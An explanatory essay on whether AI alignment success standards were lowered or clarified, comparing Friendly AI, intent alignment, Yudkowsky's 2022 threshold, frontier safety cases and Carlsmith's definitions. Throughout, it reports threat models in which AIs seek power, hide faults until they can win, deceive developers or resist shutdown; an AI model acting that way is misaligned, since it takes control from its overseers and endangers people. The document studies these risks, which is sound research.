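# Were the standards for solving AI alignment lowered or clarified?

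## What is being compared: Friendly AI, alignment and safety cases

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI's aims match what people intend or value, though authors differ on how much that covers. The people who first worried about it were thinking of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky and the institute he co-founded, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called their goal Friendly AI, a superintelligence that reliably benefits humanity. They wrote about it in terms of guarantees and provable correctness. By 2026 developers and governments mostly ask instead for a structured argument that the risk from a given system is acceptable.

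Some people think this change lowered the bar. In their view, researchers could not reach the original goal, so they settled for one they could reach and kept using the word "alignment". Others think the change clarified the problem, because researchers worked out which part of the original goal would prevent a catastrophe and stopped asking for the rest. Both readings concern a success standard, which specifies what someone must show, which AI system they must show it about, and how confident they must be before alignment counts as achieved.

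### Why the wrong aims could be catastrophic

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that nothing holds AI at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to surpassing every human player in three days. An AI that can improve its own design may also get better at improving it. MIRI thinks that such a system would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that building it with anything like current methods should be expected to cause human extinction.

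The argument doesn't require AIs to be malicious. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that everyone would die if AIs held effectively all the power and had no reason, internal or external, to keep people alive. The deaths would probably be a by-product of industrial expansion. Engineers usually get things right after a number of failures, but Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, from June 2022, stresses that the first bad enough failure with a sufficiently powerful AI leaves nobody to try again. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but the lessons may not carry over.

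Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), wrote that ignorance of how to build a friendly AI is not deadly if the developers know they are ignorant, and that the obvious path to catastrophe is their mistaken belief that the AI will be friendly. A poor standard for success produces that belief, and developers who rely on one can switch on a dangerous system in good faith.

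People disagree about how likely all this is. A Lawfare discussion of a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares points out that they worry about hypothetical systems far better at reasoning and planning than any human who has ever lived, not about any AI that existed when they wrote. Redwood Research also gives reasons why AIs that took over might spare people: they might care about humans a little, or someone else might compensate them for keeping humans alive. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI scientist whom MIRI cites in support, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% over twenty years and, on another occasion, the existential threat at more than half. How strict a success standard should be depends partly on where in that range the true risk lies.

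### The main terms

**Friendly AI.** Yudkowsky used "Friendly" as a technical name for benevolent AI in 2001, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* describes the design features he thought such a mind would need. His account had become very demanding by December 2008, when he wrote *What I Think, If Not Why* during an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He expected an AI to rewrite itself repeatedly on its way to superintelligence, and he wanted a guarantee that its values would survive a billion rewrites unchanged. If each rewrite carried an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the values, they would survive the whole series only about 37% of the time, and a tester would need billions of trials to notice a fault that rare. Yudkowsky held that testing could not guarantee that programmers had passed on the right values in the first place.

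Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what the human species would want on reflection, where people's considered wishes cohere, and take its values from that rather than from its programmers' own favourites. He called this idea coherent extrapolated volition. The 2008 goal therefore joins two tasks that later authors often separate: finding the right values and making sure that the AI keeps them. Finding them includes value specification, the problem of stating human values precisely enough for an AI to act on them.

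**Formal proof.** In formal verification, a computer checks a proof that a program or design meets its specification, which is a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. Such a proof can cover every case within its assumptions, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody tried. The proof can't show that the specification captures what people want.

In a 2006 draft, Yudkowsky explains why anyone would hope for guarantees about a mind. No general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do, but engineers still build chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, an engineer can design one bridge and establish that it will carry 30 tons without knowing which of all possible bridges would. "Provable Friendliness", an idea often attributed to MIRI, goes further and holds that people must mathematically prove an AI Friendly before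 they build it.

The term **alignment** came in as a replacement for "Friendly AI". Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls that in 2014 MIRI and the computer scientist Stuart Russell both wanted a new name for the problem, that neither liked the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "the control problem", and that Russell suggested "the alignment problem" in conversation. MIRI's research agenda of that December applied "aligned" to a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. It gradually became clear that Russell and MIRI had meant different things by "Friendly AI". Russell meant giving an AI good goals that defer to humans, while MIRI meant getting good outcomes from powerful AI by any technical means that worked, including limiting its abilities or confining it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had written about "AI control", later adopted "alignment" at MIRI's suggestion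 and gave it a narrower sense of his own. Bensinger warned that Soares's recollections did not quite match his, and Russell has reportedly denied coining the name. The forum post *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces the term to "the value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay by Russell, and finds that "AI alignment" became popular only in 2018.

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (April 2018), Christiano defined an AI as aligned with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This is usually called intent alignment. He compared an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries their best but sometimes makes mistakes. An assistant who buys apples, believing the operator likes them, is still aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. Knowing more would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned. Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise,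 partly because it isn't clear exactly what "trying" or "wanting" means for a machine.

**Safety cases.** The safety case comes from engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and that other industries where failures kill people followed. It quotes the British defence ministry's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues) describes the aim as showing why a system's risk is acceptable. A safety case is therefore usually an acceptable-risk argument, meaning an argument that the remaining chance of harm is below a tolerable level, with no claim of certainty.

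Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written safety cases into their safety frameworks, the companies' own rules for handling dangerous abilities in their models. A formal proof can be part of the evidence in a safety case, so the two methods don't compete. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a suggestion that developers will rely at first on tests showing that a model lacks some dangerous ability, and may later turn to mathematical models and formal verification. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for the most advanced AI, or how to quantify confidence in its arguments.

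### Five questions and four standards

A complete success standard has to specify which property the AI must have, which AI must have it, how confident people must be that it does, what kind of evidence counts, and what follows if the AI falls short. Several authors left some of these open.

Yudkowsky answered the last question in September 2008 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an essay about his earlier plans for building AI. He concluded that only one rule would have saved him: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

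In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept an AI that could perform a pivotal act if its chance of killing more than a billion people were below 50%, however its builders achieved that. "Pivotal act" is MIRI's term for one large action that stops others from building a dangerous AI.

The 2025 example, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), outlines an argument that some future developer might make. The argument concerns a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company. It works for perhaps twelve hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The developers train it through debate, in which two AIs argue over an answer and a judge picks the winner. The rules are meant to make honesty the winning strategy. The developers must then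 show that the trained AI errs in no more than a small fraction of cases, written ε, and that in this setting so few errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues did not think that current techniques could support a strong argument of this kind.

| | Friendly AI, 2008 | Christiano, 2018 | Yudkowsky, 2022 | Safety case sketch, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Which property?** | Values drawn from humanity's considered wishes, which self-improvement never alters | The AI is trying to do what its operator wants | The AI performs a pivotal act without killing everyone | The AI takes no action of its own that could lead to egregious harm |
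| **Which AI?** | One that improves itself into a superintelligence | "Powerful" AI, at no stated level | One strong enough for a pivotal act, on the first try that could be fatal | A slightly superhuman research agent in an offline data centre |
| **How confident?** | A guarantee that holds through a billion self-modifications | Not stated | Less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people | An error rate of at most ε, with no number for ε |
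| **What evidence?** | Deep understanding of the design and strong guarantees; testing is not enough | Not stated | Anything that gives justifiable cause for belief | Theory and proofs about the training method, with experiments and tests |
| **If it falls short?** | Do not proceed | Not stated | Probably everyone dies, with no second try | A decision-maker can reject the case |

Several answers changed at once, so "lowered" may be true of one row and false of another. It looks most plausible for the level of confidence required. In 2008, Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that would hold through a billion rewrites of the AI's code. In 2022, he would accept a slightly less than 50% chance of a billion deaths. In both cases, he had in mind an AI that could kill everyone.

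The ε of 2025 can't be compared directly with an error rate for a superintelligence, because the AI and its surroundings are different. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues rely on a "low-stakes" setting, where the most damage any single decision could do, multiplied by the delay before the developers next retrain the system, is small compared with everything at stake. If a research agent in an offline data centre gives a false answer, its developers can still catch the next one and retrain it, but if a superintelligence corrupts its own values, there may be nobody left who can correct anything. A fairly high error rate in the data centre could therefore leave the world safer than a much lower one for a superintelligence. Meeting the 2025 standard would also settle little about superintelligence, since Buhl, Pfau and colleagues assume a system that is not extremely superhuman.

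Christiano's definition requires a narrower property than Friendliness, because it leaves out the question of which values are right. In one respect it is stricter than MIRI's use of "alignment". MIRI counted a secure box among the tools for solving the problem, but Christiano excluded it, because an AI with hostile aims is not trying to do what its operator wants, however secure the box is. His column lacks a confidence level because he was defining a word rather than writing a rule for when to release a system, so its absence is not a sign of leniency. But anyone who wanted to use his definition to hold a system back would first have to add a threshold and a way to test whether the system meets it.

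The evidence required did not simply become less rigorous over time. Yudkowsky's 2022 standard allows any method, while the 2025 sketch centres on theory about training and requires a mathematical proof that the debate procedure closely approximates a far longer one that is infeasible to run.

The last row mixes what would happen in the world with what a developer must do about it. Yudkowsky's rule in 2008 was to stop. The entry for 2025 comes from the general scheme of Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in which reviewers challenge a safety case and a decision-maker then accepts it or sends it back. They expected the method to be most useful at first for decisions inside companies, so the decision-maker may well work for the company that wants to release the system.

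## The case that the standards were lowered

People who think the standards fell rarely set out the whole case in one place. They make parts of it in blog posts, conference papers and comment threads, often while arguing about something else. Four arguments recur, and each could hold even if the others fail.

### The word "alignment" came to cover easier work

In 2022 Nate Soares explained why he preferred to say that he cared about AI "alignment" rather than AI "safety". He thought that "alignment" was also sliding backwards on the "semantic treadmill", where people coin a term for a hard problem, others apply it to an easier one, and the first group has to find a new term. He thought he might soon need another word himself. He particularly feared that people would swap the hard problem of alignment for an easy one. The hard problem is to build an AI that can safely end the period in which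 somebody might build a deadly one. The easy problem is to build an AI that is safe because it is useless, and then argue that it counts as advanced AI.

Soares accepted modest levels of confidence, including Yudkowsky's 50% threshold. He compared the task to finding a circuit that gives the right answer only some of the time. If the circuit is right in 51% of runs and the runs are independent, the majority answer over 10,000 runs is right about 98% of the time, so most of the difficulty is in getting above 50%. Developers can't repeat runs this way with a superintelligence that might kill everyone, so the comparison supports a looser claim, that developers who got the risk from a really powerful AI below 50% would already understand most of what they needed. In Soares's view, then, developers lower the standard mainly by changing which AI has to meet it.

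In *Alignment and safety part one* (2026), David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute, says that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015, partly to gain respectability, and stretched it to cover problems like preventing self-driving car crashes. "Alignment" then became the narrower word for the extinction problem. More recently, a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. One reader replied that "friendliness" was still the best term, because an ant doesn't care whether a vastly superior being is "aligned" with it as long as the being is friendly to ants.

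Krueger's sequel, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, puts the turning point at GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could translate a list of fruit if a user set the list up cleverly, but it didn't follow instructions. Developers used alignment techniques to turn it into a product, and many researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want, rather than the older problem of getting an AI to *want* to do what people want. Krueger lists five confusions that followed, such as assuming people can safely hand control to an AI because it obeys commands. He notes that all five make the situation look better than it is. Random drift in a word's meaning would produce some errors in the other direction.

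The argument then runs:

1. "Alignment" began as a name for the problem of keeping a very powerful AI from acting against people.
2. Researchers and companies now also use it for getting today's models to follow instructions, which is easier.
3. Many listeners still take "alignment is going well" as news about the very powerful AI.
4. So success at the easier task passes for success at the harder one.

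Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) give the argument some scholarly support in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. They find that "AI alignment" once meant preventing AI takeover but now also covers carrying out tasks reliably and avoiding harm to society. Progress on one of these goals can set back another. For example, a model that makes fewer false statements is more reliable but also more competent, which makes it more dangerous if it has hidden aims. A developer could therefore truthfully report better alignment in a year when the risk of takeover rose.

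Some of the people who first worried about alignment have already adopted a new word. A MIRI post (2023) referred to an "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)" problem. *Language and My Frustration Continue in Our RSI* suspects that "loss of control" is losing its force too, because people now apply it to deployed systems and it starts to sound as manageable as a skidding car. It presents this as an impression and asks readers whether they share it.

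Christiano gave the most direct reply in *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*. He denied that "alignment" had ever meant only survival, since Russell's and MIRI's original senses were both broader. He thought the community was bad at defining its words, not that outsiders had corrupted a pure term, and he singled out Yudkowsky's catch-all use of "alignment", which invites endless argument about what counts. His opponent in the thread gave up the claim that "alignment" had only ever referred to preventing extinction, and made the narrower claim that some of what OpenAI calls alignment, such as teaching a model to understand instructions better, is really an improvement in ability.

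Christiano's history is hard to dispute, but it weakens the argument less than it first appears to. If the early meanings of "alignment" were broader than survival, the shift to instruction-following was larger. His reply does show that nobody can prove from vocabulary alone that the standard was lowered. A company could use "alignment" loosely in its announcements and still hold its most powerful systems to a strict test. The argument therefore also has to establish what the early researchers required and what companies now require before they go ahead with such systems.

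### Practice problems became the goal

Researchers in the 2010s had no superintelligence to experiment on, so they worked on small problems that seemed to have the same structure as aligning one. One of the best known comes from the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, discussed it in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018). Designers reward a robot only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. Turner called avoiding such side effects a major open problem in AI safety. He proposed "whitelisting", which penalizes the robot for any change to its surroundings that is not on an approved list. He was fairly confident that this would help in the short to medium term, but doubted that it would work for much more capable systems.

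Abram Demski objected in the comments that work of this kind could make matters worse. If a large literature produced methods that stopped household robots from breaking vases but failed for very intelligent systems, people might install those methods and think they had been careful enough. Under Turner's penalty, he said, a capable AI might try to hold everything in the universe still. It might also cure a patient and then kill them, because a living patient would go on to cause changes that aren't on the whitelist. Demski also feared that high scores on test cases would crowd out deeper research. Turner replied that he had simplified the problem on purpose to see which difficulties remained, and that he didn't expect DeepMind to install whitelisting and declare the work finished. Demski apologised for his tone and said he would not have objected if Turner had presented the method as something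 interesting that doesn't work.

People who think the standards fell see Demski's fear as a prediction that came true. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Researchers took up small problems as practice for the hard one.
2. A solution to a small problem counts towards the hard one only if it still works for a far more capable AI.
3. Researchers and companies now count such solutions as progress on alignment without showing that they would still work.
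4. So they have put the practice problem in the place of the real one.

One reply is that researchers never presented these as practice problems. In a 2023 LessWrong exchange, one commenter revisited a 2019 post by Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov about household robots that break things because their designers forgot to mention those things. The commenter imagined that by 2029 somebody builds a robot that cleans a room well, breaks nothing, respects ordinary moral rules and lets people switch it off. A natural reading of the 2019 post is that building it would solve a substantial part of the problem. The commenter expected many readers to say instead that they had never thought this was the hard part. On this account, pessimists raised the bar by disowning a problem once language models began to handle it.

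Another participant cited Demski's comment as proof that somebody had refused in advance to count the household version. The first commenter answered that Demski had asked for methods that would scale to superintelligence, which is different from predicting that the household version would be easy. That seems right. Demski's comment shows that at least one researcher kept the two problems separate in 2018, but it contains no prediction about which would be solved first.

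Researchers in the thread also looked back at their own past views. Christiano said his main worries from 2014 to 2020 had been AIs whose proposals people could not understand and AIs that behaved well only until they could get away with behaving badly. Shah conceded more, saying that when he joined the field in late 2017 he thought the task was to write down a goal that an AI could safely pursue, which he now considered clearly wrong. But he warned against reading too much into papers from the period, because authors could not always give their real reasons for the work. He had heard second-hand of a reviewer who found a paper technically solid but rejected it because its motivation was the safety of human-level AI. If that was common, the published record makes the practice problems look more like the goal than they were.

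In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a related correction to the top of his old essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. People were citing the essay as evidence that he had expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding human values. He said it was about how complex those values are, and so how much developers would have to get an AI to *want*. A chatbot that understands instructions therefore doesn't refute the essay. The 2023 commenter had a stronger point in mind, that GPT-4 mostly acts on people's intentions as well as understanding them.

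Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, turned this complaint into a general charge against Yudkowsky and Soares. They published it on the website of their own AI company, Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer. The charge still deserves a reply, because if every solved problem is then said not to have been the hard one, no evidence could count in favour of optimism.

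A 2026 exchange on LessWrong contains a partial answer. One writer said in advance that more or less solving "some of the medium-hard parts" would not much change their view of the hard parts, "and you can't accuse me of goalpost moving". Their example was a method for reading an AI's internal workings that needs extra work after every advance in AI. Its inventors might say they had mostly solved the problem, but the writer would say they had completely solved the easy half, which concerns what the AI already represents explicitly, and had not started on the rest.

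The other participant replied that the middle of the problem might matter most. If AIs just short of superintelligence will align superintelligence, people need only align AIs up to that point, and success so far is close to success overall. The writer answered that aligning those AIs well enough to trust them with the job would require solving most of the hard parts first.

The writer declared this position in advance, so it isn't a moved goalpost, and that answers half of the charge. To answer the other half, the writer would have to name a result that would count, and a general prediction that the hard parts lie further on does not do that. Whether the practice problems have replaced the real one also depends on what developers plan to do about superintelligence. If they have a serious plan to hand the hard parts to trustworthy AIs, they have postponed those parts rather than forgotten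 them.

### The danger did not shrink when the requirement did

This argument grants that researchers learned a great deal after 2008 and asks which of those lessons could justify a weaker requirement.

1. A standard should be as strict as the danger calls for.
2. A superintelligence with the wrong aims is as dangerous now as it was in 2008.
3. People weakened the requirement because they could not see how to meet it.
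4. So the change was a concession.

MIRI still holds to something like the old rule. Its 2025 version of *The Problem* says that nobody should build superintelligence at least until there is a scientific consensus that doing so won't destroy humanity. In the comments, Yudkowsky argued that slow progress would not remove the problem of the first fatal failure. He compared developers to people raising a dragon that will one day be able to burn down their city, and said it makes no difference whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow. In his example, two dozen things change between AIs whose failures people can observe and AIs whose failures kill the observers. Careful developers see early signs of 12 of these changes and imagine another six, but they meet the remaining six for the first time when a mistake is fatal.

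Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research accepted that the two situations differ and that some risk always remains, but he denied that this makes failure likely. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, so anyone who argues that a method will fail in new conditions has to explain what about those conditions would break it. He worried most about an AI that actively works against its developers, because it would hide its faults until it could win. People will also have capable help and clear warning if AIs of roughly human ability exist for some years before vastly superhuman ones. One participant thought that a three-year gap between the two would make takeover about three times less likely.

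Some researchers now think the danger has shrunk by more than that. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Another researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quit his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. If they are right, the second premise is false and some loosening of the standards is justified, but not much. Taking the midpoints of his ranges, Dalrymple's estimate fell by a factor of about seven, which still leaves roughly a 1 in 15 chance of human extinction.

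Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, attacks the old requirement. He quotes MIRI's demand that AI development stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem, and says it treats alignment as solvable once and for all. He argues that human values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI, and that no general procedure can certify that a complex system will behave well in every situation it might meet. Even well-aligned systems, he adds, can do harm through their effects on each other and on institutions. He sees safety as a continuing task, so in his view dropping an impossible requirement meant giving up nothing. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* makes a similar point by comparing the "solution" to a single paper on how to achieve permanent marital bliss. A commenter there partly disagreed, and blamed safety-minded companies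 for treating alignment purely as a machine-learning problem and ignoring its philosophical side.

MIRI can answer Großmann that if nobody can meet the requirement, nobody should build the system, as Yudkowsky's 2008 rule about safe ground already implied. The impossibility of a guarantee excuses developers only if they have to go ahead, and any developer can stop. If only one developer stopped, the danger would remain because rivals could continue, so MIRI asks everyone to stop.

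The argument is weaker in its second premise, about superintelligence. Many of the newer standards are for less capable systems. A looser requirement for a less dangerous AI lowers the standard only if developers carry it over to superintelligence, or if the risk they accept today is already too high for current systems. Whether either is true is a question of fact. Russell, who demands far safer systems, makes the second claim.

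### Developers set the standard that they have to meet

The last argument is about incentives:

1. AI companies largely write the rules for when their own models are safe enough, and judge whether they have met them.
2. A strict rule can cost a company money and let its competitors get ahead.
3. People in that position tend to settle on rules they can meet, even when they are sincere.
4. So the fact that companies have adopted a standard is poor evidence that it is strict enough.

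This conclusion removes one reason to think the newer standards came from a better understanding of the problem, but it doesn't show that any standard was lowered.

The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* made an early version of this argument. It observed that work described as preventing extinction seemed to be solving "the age-old (and notoriously important) problem" of building something people will pay for. Commercial pressure doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous, but customers notice rude or unhelpful answers at once and can't tell whether a future model would try to seize power. Krueger adds that when companies call a model aligned, they mean that it seems aligned to them. He calls the problem of telling whether alignment has worked the assurance problem, and thinks it may be much harder than alignment itself. He also says that nobody knows how aligned is aligned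 enough, which leaves each company to decide for itself.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. They publish results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control.

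Companies and their defenders can reply that outsiders are gaining a say. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed the idea in an essay, modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokerage firms. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators. Such scrutiny can expose problems, as it did in recent audits cited by Großmann, which found gaps in the monitoring of deployed systems.

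So far the reply weakens the first premise but does not overturn it. Brokerage firms fund the body Hassabis used as his model, so a similar body for AI would still depend on the companies it judged. Huo also reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and the science behind their tests. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) adds that giving evaluators access does not guarantee useful results. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" and "verifying". An auditor checks a claim against a standard, and where no standard exists, the company's own judgement takes its place.

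The strength of the argument depends on how companies have behaved when a rule became burdensome. They have revised their rules several times, and the argument would be stronger if a company had loosened one just as a model was about to break it. On the other side, Cotra notes that after a wave of incidents in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Both were evidently willing to give up some speed, though they slowed down voluntarily and could speed up again.

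## The case that the standards were clarified

People who defend the newer standards say that the old one put several problems under one name. To build a Friendly AI in the sense of 2008, developers had to make an AI want to help people, work out what people value, keep those values intact through a billion rewrites, and get the whole future right. Treating these as a single problem makes it impossible to ask which of them would kill people if left unsolved. If developers need to solve only some of them before building a superintelligence, they can leave the rest out of the standard without making anyone less safe.

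### Trying to help and knowing how

In 2018, Christiano defined alignment narrowly, as trying to do what the operator wants. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* lists ways an aligned assistant can still fail. The assistant can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or not realise that the operator would mind it. It can even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Alignment in this sense doesn't guarantee safety, because it covers only the assistant's motives.

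"What the operator wants" is ambiguous. In Christiano's example, the operator prefers oranges to apples. An AI could aim at oranges, which the operator happens to want, or it could aim at whatever the operator wants and try to find out what that is. Christiano meant the latter, which philosophers call the *de dicto* reading. Such an AI asks about fruit if the choice matters enough to justify the interruption. Its developers don't need a finished account of human values before they switch it on, because finding out what people value becomes part of the AI's job. They still need to make "what the operator wants" clear enough to guide an AI's behaviour, and Christiano counted that as part of the alignment problem.

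In the comments, Rohin Shah explained why he preferred Christiano's split between motivation and competence to the usual one between defining the right behaviour and getting an AI to optimise for it. Under the usual split, even a slight error in the definition can be disastrous, because a powerful optimiser takes the error to an extreme. Shah expected an AI that meant well but lacked competence to make mostly small mistakes, and he hoped that slightly faulty motives would also do little harm. He added that humans can honestly try to help each other, though none could work out the best possible behaviour for someone else's goals, and that the older approach had produced many negative results and few positive ones. A sceptic can fairly reply that only the point about small errors concerns what would cause a catastrophe, while the last two concern what researchers can achieve.

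Wei Dai, another commenter, thought the split might be very useful but objected to calling only one half of it "alignment". Christiano's definition moves to the competence side some problems that Dai considers crucial and urgent, such as helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. The narrow name implies that these problems matter less, and Dai said even using it felt like agreeing with Christiano's ranking. Dai also thought a well-meaning AI could damage people's values by accident. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or it might try to help with an ethical question and produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

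Christiano conceded that it was bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research, and that he shouldn't have written that the problems he left out were much less urgent. He didn't think it obvious that alignment should come first. He kept the definition because the problems seemed different in kind and he wanted people to be able to compare them. *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019) maps competence and coping with AI's impacts as separate branches alongside alignment.

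After that reply, anyone who says the excluded problems can wait has to argue for that separately and can't just cite the definition. Shah suggested that a well-motivated AI would easily see that it should help people understand their values, and that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. Dai asked how it would know which actions those were. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might want every resource spent on stopping space colonisation, and would then see spending on anything else as an irreversible loss. An AI with very little idea of its operator's values would have to treat almost any action as possibly irreversible.

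*Current work in AI alignment*, a summary of a talk by Christiano (2020), gives another reason for putting motives first: competence may improve with time, but the problem of intent will probably persist however sophisticated AI becomes. That is a good reason to work on intent now, but it answers Dai only if AIs get better at ethics at least as fast as they get better at persuasion, and the argument doesn't show that they will.

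Another critic doubted that motives and competence can be cleanly separated. An AI that infers what people want by watching what they do can infer an entirely wrong goal if it starts from poor assumptions about human behaviour. In one sense it is still trying to do what its user wants, yet it might do as much damage as an AI that never tried to. The critic asked how to distinguish being wrong about the user's wishes from pursuing something unrelated. Christiano's definition doesn't settle this, though the distinction matters a good deal for the most dangerous errors.

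### What counts as solving the problem

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers full superintelligence rather than an AI that would be easier to align. He starts from two goals. The first is to avoid "loss of control", in which AIs that seek power against the intentions of their designers and users become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. The second is to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases, whether or not people use them.

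Carlsmith counts losing control as failure. People have solved the problem if they achieve both goals, build superintelligent agents, and can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities. If they never build such agents, they have "avoided" the problem. If they build them but can safely use them only for, say, mathematical research, they have "handled" it.

In his earlier notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* (2024), Carlsmith rejected a much lower standard, an AI that can do one extraordinary task with a less than 50% chance of killing everyone. In 2022, Yudkowsky said he would accept something close to this. But Carlsmith's definition is weaker than several others, and he gives a reason for setting each aside.

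| Stricter goal | What it would require | Why Carlsmith sets it aside |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety at all scales** | The ability to go on safely to the most powerful AI that anyone could ever build | The first superintelligences can do nearly all of this work. If they try their hardest and fail, humans would have failed too |
| **Fully competitive safety** | Safety so cheap that careful developers can keep pace with extremely reckless ones | Safety has to be cheap enough only for the competition that actually exists, and most developers have their own reasons to avoid losing control |
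| **Permanent safety** | A world secure against loss of control for ever | Seeking that much security means trying to control the future too tightly |
| **Near-term safety** | No loss of control for roughly the first few decades after the first superintelligences | Aligning an AI is one task and stabilising the world with it is another. Some ways of stabilising it, through heavy top-down control, are frightening too |
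| **Complete alignment** | Superintelligences that fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection | People can get the main benefits without it, especially if they can still limit and correct the AI |

Near-term safety differs from the other things Carlsmith leaves out of his definition, because he doesn't claim that people can do without it. He omits it mainly to keep his essays to technical questions. By the time one developer solves the problem in his sense, a rogue AI may already be loose, or the developer may have too little power to restrain more reckless rivals. He says such a solution is far from enough to prevent loss of control, even in the near term, so it would be a misuse of his definition to treat it as the whole test for going ahead.

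Carlsmith also thinks that earlier writers conflated the question of how to stop AIs from seeking power in ways nobody intended with the question of how to make sure things go well if AIs hold power without having seized it. A reader of his notes tested him on this with a scenario in which AIs, most of them with alien goals, gain legal rights and over time lawfully acquire most of the wealth and political power, while humans survive and thrive. Carlsmith replied that he would call this a takeover if AIs not descended from humans ended up with most of the power, and a bad one if their goals made the future nearly worthless. He added that the question was pushing him towards counting only uncooperative takeovers.

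In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith more or less separates AIs taking power from people giving it to them. If people hand over power voluntarily and the AIs never go rogue, he doesn't count the result as a loss of control, though he notes that it can still be bad. The separation makes sense, since training an AI not to lie to its developers is a different task from deciding how much of the economy AIs should own. It also means that a world could meet his definition of solving alignment and still have a future nobody would have chosen.

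Another reader thought the definition was too broad because it would count the problem as solved even if people got useful work out of superintelligences only through intense and exploitative control. The reader wanted to add a condition that people not control AIs much more harshly than they now consider acceptable for humans. Carlsmith answered that good behaviour nearly always comes from a mixture of motives and limited options, in both humans and AIs. But he admitted that it sounds odd to say "solved" when the AIs are like prisoners who would kill their keepers at the first decent opportunity. He said that perhaps he should talk instead about solving the extinction risk from power-seeking AI. That would describe his concern more clearly, but he would also be conceding that "alignment" used to mean something more.

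### Whether an AI's values must be exactly right

Of the goals Carlsmith sets aside, complete alignment is the closest to Friendliness as Yudkowsky described it in 2008, so the case for clarification depends heavily on it. The old argument for exact values was that a superintelligence with long-term goals would pursue them to an extreme and resist anyone who tried to correct it. If its goals were even slightly wrong, the result would be worthless by human standards, so the goals had to be exactly right from the start.

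In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith accepts that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals to the extreme would leave a world of roughly no value, and that current methods probably can't get such goals exactly right. But he argues that developers should build AIs that follow instructions safely, rather than AIs of that kind. In his view, most of the safety should come from the AI's refusal to take certain actions, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown, whatever those actions might achieve. This refusal needs to hold in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets, but it doesn't need to work the way a human conscience does. He points out that image classifiers can be reliable enough for real use even though they make some mistakes that no human would make.

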